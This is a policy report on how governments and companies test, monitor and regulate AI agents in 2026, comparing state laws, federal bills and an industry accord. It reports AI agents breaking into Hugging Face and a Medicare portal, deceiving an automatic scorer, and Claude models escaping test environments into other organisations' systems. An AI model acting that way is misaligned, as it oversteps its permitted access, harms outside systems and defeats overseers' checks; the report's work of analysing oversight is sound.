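Most developers of AI agents publish little about safety testing. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information on third-party testing. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The researchers used only public information, so some companies may have done tests that they kept private, but a business choosing an agent usually cannot tell whether they did. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a researcher complains that many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent they build on it.

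### What broader tests could do, and where monitoring has to take over

Testing before release would be much more useful for agents if testers ran the whole product, not just the model, with its real tools and permissions, for as long as customers are likely to run it. They could also include tasks that have no honest solution and see whether the agent reports the problem or looks for a way around it. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. The sepsis results suggest that testers should also try several different tasks before drawing conclusions about a team.

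Testers of internal models could check the sandbox as well as the agent inside it. An outside team might have found the route through OpenAI's shared service before the agents did. OpenAI now says it will evaluate models throughout their development, including those it uses only internally, and will regularly attack its own research environments to look for weaknesses. These commitments are sensible, but no outside body has to confirm that OpenAI keeps them.

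Repeating a full government review after every update would be impractical, because companies change their models and software constantly. A narrower rule could require new tests after changes that give an agent substantially more freedom, such as access to payments or to other agents. Such a rule would still miss many combinations customers put together themselves.

Only monitoring can show what agents do in those settings. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning and actions would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it makes this claim with hindsight about a known attack. The alert of 27 June also shows that monitoring achieves little if staff can look at a warning and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes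 that the alert is false.

Monitoring requires someone who can see the agent and stop it. A developer can do both when the agent runs on the developer's service, and a customer can watch an agent on the customer's own network. But a developer can't see or stop downloaded copies of an open model. The August framework leaves out open models, for which tests before release matter most.

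## What governments learn about deployment and incidents

A developer may learn what its agents are doing by monitoring them, but a government finds out only if somebody passes the information on. Besides test results, officials need to know the scale of a model's deployment, how developers use their own models internally, and which incidents have caused serious harm or come close to it. Data on deployment scale cover how many people and businesses use the model, how many agents run on it, and how freely and in which sectors those agents act.

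Test results are hard to interpret without knowing how heavily an agent is used. If an agent does something dangerous once in a million tasks, that would happen about once every 100 days at 10,000 tasks a day, but 100 times a day at 100 million. A tester would report the same result in both cases.

| Arrangement | Test results | Deployment scale | Internal deployment | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
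| Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Compulsory and confidential | None | Training plans and security, but not use | None |
| CAISI agreements | The centre's own tests, with the developer's consent | None in the public terms | None in the public terms | None in the public terms |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Voluntary review of covered models | At most, the names of early partners | None | None |
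| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Public summaries at release | None | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public summaries at release | None so far, but the regulator can ask for more information | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

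### What the 2023 order left out

The government had never collected information about deployment, even before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order did not ask developers for the number of users or agents, and companies did not have to report harm caused by their models.

If the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly rule had taken effect, officials could have asked about usage or incidents. In a separate part of the order, Biden also told the health department to work with voluntary patient safety organisations to design a way of recording harm from AI in medical care. That programme concerned clinical errors and put no duty on the companies that train frontier models.

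A president who restored the old duty would therefore still not know how widely a model is used or what has gone wrong with it.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other training. Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

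A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces the danger, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

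When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, which may be not at all.

The act also applies to models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This requirement could have covered OpenAI's persistent research model, which ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, if the model's training exceeded the threshold. But the company would have been summarizing its own assessment, and would not have had to tell officials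 how many agents were running or what they had done.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The definition has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
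- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency. Developers file their other reports through an online portal, which is also open to the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

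A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, though they must also report incidents.

SB 53 requires disclosure but not independent testing. It can still make a company's own promises binding. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI made the promise voluntarily but could now be fined for breaking it. However, a company can avoid this risk by promising less, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

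### The incident that did not count

The law's incident definition soon proved too narrow. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's text supports that reading, since nobody is known to have died or been hurt, no account of the damage comes near $1 billion, and the agents' deception was mainly aimed at an automatic scorer. The fourth part of the definition requires both deception against the developer's controls or monitoring and a higher catastrophic risk, so it would not be enough to argue that hundreds of agents attacking another company showed such a risk.

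*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the act, describes the act's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. By that standard, a definition that leaves out the best-documented break-in by AI agents so far is a serious flaw. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

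In August, OpenAI itself called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the request to the Hugging Face attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

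In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November and, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

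If lawmakers adopt these proposals, California will go from requiring disclosure to requiring tests. Newsom has already signed two laws that prepare for this. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These laws could help supply qualified testers, but the summary from the governor's office does not mention any requirement for frontier developers to hire them.

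### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She wanted the changes because she thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity" about what developers had to do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

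The amended law closely follows California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and release reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million are also the same. The main difference is that developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

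The reporting deadlines also start at different points. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, New York's 72 hours run from when a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred. A company therefore could not wait for a full investigation once it had good reason to think something serious had happened. As in California, it has 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

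The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the reported facts change materially. This resembles registering a company more than licensing a model, because the developer must file and pay but does not need the office to approve its test results.

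The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. New York's regulator might therefore be able to ask how many agents run on a model, or in which sectors, without a new law. The answers would fill the emptiest column in the table, but a developer might challenge the request if it went far beyond the act's purposes.

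Penalties under New York's law reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill set maximums of $10 million and $30 million. For a company with billions in revenue, even the original maximums would probably matter less than the publicity of a lawsuit.

### The federal order against state AI laws

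Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to limit the effect of state AI laws. IAPP describes the order's two main tools as Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. The order could not itself cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The administration needs a court to strike down a state law or Congress to pass a federal law that overrides it. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

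So far the order has not stopped states from regulating frontier models. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later and signed its final version in March. Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. In November, California was still implementing SB 53 and considering stricter rules.

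The order may have had less visible effects, since a state that depends on broadband money might quietly drop a bill. New York did weaken its penalties, but Hochul gave a different reason for seeking changes, and bringing New York's act closer to California's law also addressed the complaint about conflicting state rules. A company operating in both states can now use much the same framework and release report for each, but it still has to meet two deadlines for reporting incidents.

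### The Medicare breach under each set of rules

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. The date comes from *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that compiles press reports and OpenAI's own account. The agent reached four government systems. It made a server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without a private account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

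OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

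None of the five arrangements in the table would clearly have required a report. For the sake of the dates, assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 15 August and that every arrangement applied:

- Under Executive Order 14110, OpenAI would have owed the Commerce Department its red-team results, but no notice of a breach. Under the proposed quarterly rule, officials could have asked about incidents, but no fixed deadline would have applied until they did.
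- The public terms of the CAISI agreements contain no duty to report incidents to the centre or to anyone else.
- Executive Order 14409 concerns models that a developer plans to release and contains no incident deadline.
- California would have required a report to the Office of Emergency Services by 30 August, but only for a critical safety incident. The published facts include no death, injury or catastrophic damage, and no deception of OpenAI.
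- New York would have required a report to its new office by 18 August if OpenAI already reasonably believed that the breach qualified. Since the state shares California's definition of catastrophic risk, it probably would not have qualified there either.

Even if the breach had qualified, the report would have gone to an American state office under both state laws. The only possible exception was California's 24-hour rule for threats to life, which could have led to a foreign authority because it refers to whichever agency is appropriate for the incident. The published accounts don't suggest that the Medicare breach put anyone's life at risk.

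Faster reporting would also have removed only part of the delay. If the assumed date is right, 58 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and 26 passed afterwards. Meeting California's deadline would have shortened the delay by 11 days, and meeting New York's would have shortened it by 23. To avoid the first 58 days, OpenAI would have had to notice the agent's activity when it happened, which depends on monitoring.

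The Australian government lost time as well. Staff read the email on 11 September but did not tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, until the 15th. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found delays in the emails and texts that officials exchanged. Reporting to a named contact might have saved more time than a shorter deadline for emailing a general inbox.

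### The first incident figures

Neither state law has yet produced an official count of AI incidents. New York's reporting duty has not begun, and California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. California's page for the report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none as filed. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents that officials have reviewed. A low number might mean that little has gone wrong, or that most of what went wrong did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

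OpenAI publishes the most useful public list of incidents. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents, and no commitment to notify governments when a model crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI began publishing individual cases after the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers one batch, released in September. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that the total had reached 19 by 16 October and that most of the cases dated from May or June.

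This list covers far more than SB 53 would have required, and it gives other developers concrete failures to check for. But OpenAI chose what counted as an incident, how much to say and when to publish, and many of the cases were several months old by then. The number of incidents also cannot show whether OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than a competitor's, because a company that looks harder or publishes more will have a longer list and, without a common definition of an incident, may look worse.

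The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also has a voluntary arrangement for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats to frontier models and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the arrangement works in practice or how much members use it.

Officials can also force a company to hand over information after an incident. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, then subpoenaed it for details about its security and the risks of its models. The state sued on 16 November. It claims that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI misled the public about safety, Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. A lawsuit can bring out internal documents that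 no summary would contain, but it starts after the damage and may take years.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside evaluators assess them from inside the company. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

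These arrangements address internal deployment better than any of the federal ones. An embedded evaluator can see how a company uses a model before there is a product to review, and can ask questions that the writers of the reporting form did not anticipate. The comparison with bank examiners is generous, because bank examiners work for a public authority and have legal powers, while these evaluators are there at the companies' invitation.

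In its first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. A government relying on company summaries would probably miss this kind of correction.

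But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The concern is plausible, since competitors could copy what makes AI research faster, but it also suits a company with valuable secrets. Readers know that METR saw the redacted evidence and kept its conclusion, so they don't have to rely on the company's word alone, but they cannot check the reasoning themselves. A government official with secure access could check it without making the evidence public.

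### How little is public about scale

Developers publish some usage data, mostly about people and much less about agents. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) counted about 700 million weekly users, who sent some 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. The study covered ChatGPT's consumer product, so it cannot show how many agents businesses had built on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's usage research comes closer to measuring autonomy. Its September 2025 Economic Index report found that 77% of the business use it sampled through the company's programming interface followed automation patterns, in which the customer hands over a task. That figure does not show how many agents were running, what permissions they had or how long they worked alone.

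OpenAI also publishes regular reports on malicious use, which name hostile groups and include figures such as the number of banned accounts. These reports help officials follow attackers' activity, but they are not designed to record what AI agents do on their own.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored leading developers on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. The researchers changed some of the indicators and added new companies, so the fall does not reflect only changes in companies' conduct. The subjects on which companies were least open included how their models are used after release and the effects of that use. None of the government arrangements routinely collects this information either, so officials may know little more about it than the public does.

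A short standard form could fix much of this. Developers might use it to report the approximate number of active agents, the share that can spend money or run code without approval, and the main sectors in which customers use them. The figures would be imperfect, because customers often do not tell a developer what they are building, and nobody can count agents that run on downloaded copies of an open model. Even rough ranges would help officials decide which failures to worry about.

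### The reasons for confidentiality

Companies and governments have good reasons to keep some of this information private. In the findings at the end of SB 53 (*CA SB53*), the California Legislature wrote that releasing incident reports, internal risk assessments and employees' reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The act therefore exempts all three from the state's public records law. In the Medicare breach, for example, a public report explaining how the agent got in would have helped attackers until the agency repaired its server. Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to report borderline cases, although a deadline and a penalty should also encourage them to report.

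A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, along with anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is a reasonable compromise because an investigator can later compare the two versions.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for basic statistics, because an attacker would learn very little from the number of incidents in a year, their general type, or the average time between an event and its discovery. California plans to publish figures of roughly this kind, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company was involved in a serious incident.

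Confidentiality should also not prevent warnings from reaching the people who need them. California's emergency office and Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments or the private owners of systems that an agent has entered, so it would not have covered Services Australia or Hugging Face.

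## September to December 2026: a new accord and competing bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to control and audit their own models. The same day, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have given a federal board access to models 45 days before release, and two senators confirmed that their talks on another bill had stalled. By early December, members of Congress had written several much stronger proposals, but none had become law.

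### The White House accord

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had made a testing agreement with CAISI in May, was not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

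- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
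- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking reflected recent incidents at three of the six companies. Besides OpenAI's break-ins, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got online from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident.

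The layers fit what went wrong at OpenAI quite well. Its staff had seen warning signs more than a month before the Hugging Face attack but let the experiments continue. A team responsible for checking that problems get fixed might have stopped the experiments. The controls also start in training, so unlike the review in Trump's June order, they cover models that a company never plans to release.

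But the auditors and internal teams report to the company's own board. The four layers include no government testing or publication of results, and only the company can delay a model. The blocked Senate bill would have let a federal body examine the model itself, for longer than the 30 days developers can offer under the June order.

A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Breaking it could still damage a company's reputation, and a state might use the broken promise as evidence if it accused the company of misleading the public. The government still has the export controls it used against Anthropic in June, although their legal basis is disputed.

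The people involved disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord acknowledges that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense.

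Within a week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which sets a date for one of the accord's vaguer promises. Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought evaluators into their companies in October and November, so the deadline may matter more for the other signatories.

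### The proposals in Congress

The House debate began in June with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It closely resembled the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, requiring safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its main duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

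Unlike those state laws, the draft would require an independent verification organisation to audit each large developer's safety framework, governance and handling of risks twice a year. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), CAISI's director could order extra audits and would receive the reports. Auditors could refer violations to federal and state prosecutors, and would have to do so if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

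In return, the draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, states would have kept most of their authority over how people and businesses use AI. The audit duties would also have expired after three years, so federal law would not have blocked state rules for long without replacing them.

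Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the override. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said. Other critics called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry". One provision supports their concern about enforcement. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, state attorneys general could sue, but the federal government could freeze any such lawsuit by filing its own. An administration friendly to a company could therefore take over a state's case and pursue it less vigorously. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats in the House nevertheless supported the draft.

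The table compares the accord with the main proposals in Congress.

| Proposal | Testing | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release | Penalties | State laws | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September) | Companies promise controls and outside audits | Auditors and a board committee | The company | None | Unaffected | Controls begin in training |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Outside audits twice a year | CAISI's director; the public gets transparency reports | Auditors can only refer violations to prosecutors | Up to $1 million a day | Three-year override of rules on development | Audits cover governance and risk monitoring |
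| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Developers assess risks; outside organisations continually assess the largest developers | Commerce; the public gets redacted reports | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Override on transparency, audits and incident reports | Large developers report its risks; emergency orders can suspend it |
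| Senate duty-of-care draft (September) | Still in dispute | No published text | Government, subject to a court challenge | No published text | Override | No published text |
| Cantwell framework (October) | Continuous, by government and outside groups | Testers; the public gets risks and safeguards | Heightened review, with powers still open | Still open, possibly civil or criminal | No override reported | Standards cover escapes from test environments |
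| SAFE AI Act (November outline, December draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government | Commerce Secretary | Civil penalties | States can go further | Tests before internal use |

### The FRONTIER Act: outside auditors and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the core of the June draft without the sections on workforce, cybersecurity and research. The bill also included an emergency power for the government to restrict models.

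The bill sorts developers into three tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, must also publish a safety framework, undergo an independent audit every year and register with the Commerce Department. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must hire a licensed verification organisation that can examine its unredacted records at any time.

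The FRONTIER Act counts development spending as well as revenue, so it would treat a young laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in development spending as a large developer. The June draft's main duties would not apply to that laboratory. Counting spending is sensible because a company can build a dangerous model before it earns much from customers.

Suppose a very large developer is using an unreleased model for its own research, and its auditor finds that the model could soon contribute to a catastrophe. The dates below are invented, but the steps follow the official summary.

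- 1 March: The auditor reaches its conclusion. It has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.
- 5 March: The Secretary issues a provisional order suspending the company's use of the model. The company must get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
- 8 March: The company asks for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can later take the dispute to the federal district court in Washington.
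- 19 April: The provisional order expires after 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issue a final order.
- 18 July: The final order expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

If the company ignored the provisional order for its full 45 days, a single continuing violation could cost it up to $450 million, and wilful violations would be a crime. By comparison, the maximum fine for refusing to report under Biden's order was $10,000.

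Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when its two models went offline without a hearing. The bill would require every emergency order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. It would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, although they might still argue, as Commerce did in June, that they were acting against foreign military intelligence.

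The bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident and, unlike California's law, does not limit this to cases involving death or injury, according to the summary. The Hugging Face attack would therefore probably have required a report to Commerce. The bill also applies directly to internal use, requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from it and allowing the Secretary to suspend it.

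The bill's standard for auditors is much less precise. They must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about a model that speeds up drug research but slightly raises the chance of an engineered pandemic. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because the developer hires them. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Commerce Department to license auditors and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on how independent they are.

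The July summary does not require a developer to wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model. An auditor with constant access could warn of a danger before release, but only an imminent catastrophic risk would trigger the emergency process. The developer could still release a model with a serious but less immediate problem.

### The SAFE AI Act: government testers inside companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to their release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include civil penalties, emergency authority and "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The full discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Beyer's announcement on Targeted News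 Service.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how the testing would work. Government evaluators stationed inside AI companies would test each model before the company deployed it internally or released it. The model would have to meet safety standards written by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release if the results looked unacceptably dangerous.

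Under this design, auditors would not depend on the developer for business. It would also cover models that are not meant for sale, such as OpenAI's persistent research system, which was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If evaluators inside the company had access to training environments as well as finished models, they might also notice problems that begin in training, as OpenAI's did.

The draft would also let CAISI require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into building them, and to keep a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other major bill in Congress does this directly. The power would be hard to use well because officials would need a reliable measure of capability growth and a way to judge how much is too much.

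The act's biggest practical weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, routine testing would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the end of his term. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would need time to hire evaluators and write standards, but companies could release several generations of models during those 18 months.

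*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in November, has a similar design and suggests a way to write the standards. Within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would agree on a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. The scale is modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The comparison helps in deciding how strict the safeguards should be, but a laboratory's hazard depends mostly on which pathogen it holds, whereas an AI agent's behaviour can change a great deal with its tools and instructions.

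Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further on releases than the SAFE AI Act. It would set up a full licensing system, under which developers would need official approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, a launch could go ahead unless officials stepped in to stop it. A slow or understaffed regulator might therefore miss a dangerous model under the SAFE AI Act, or hold up a safe one under Schiff's bill.

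Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This fits the release of GPT-5.6, which came only after the government agreed, but the administration's published order rules out using its review as a licensing requirement. Schiff would replace occasional pressure with a legal requirement for every covered model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

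On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to act before it adjourned. The company's requests included common protocols for testing and independent assessment, compulsory monitoring for misalignment, and evaluations that developers must complete before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI also wanted developers to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls.

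These requests went much further than the accord OpenAI signed 20 days later. OpenAI had recently lost control of its own agents and had good reason to show that it took the problem seriously. The day after Lehane published the requests, OpenAI first notified the Australian agency concerned of the Medicare breach, nearly four weeks after discovering it. That delay would have been hard to defend if the law had required prompt notice.

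OpenAI also has commercial reasons to prefer national rules. One set of requirements would be easier to follow than several, and a large company can better afford testing and audits than a new competitor. Stanciuc warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. In the meantime, OpenAI is also supporting state laws, including four California bills. Its strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism", is for states to create a common standard that Congress can later adopt nationwide.

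In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in an earlier OpenAI blueprint for federal rules, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The same concern is a practical objection to moving quickly on the FRONTIER Act, which gives officials 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks and auditors. It is a good reason to fund the development of tests now, but a weaker reason to delay incident reports or access for inspectors, since neither requires a finished test.

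On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only after convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill in Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

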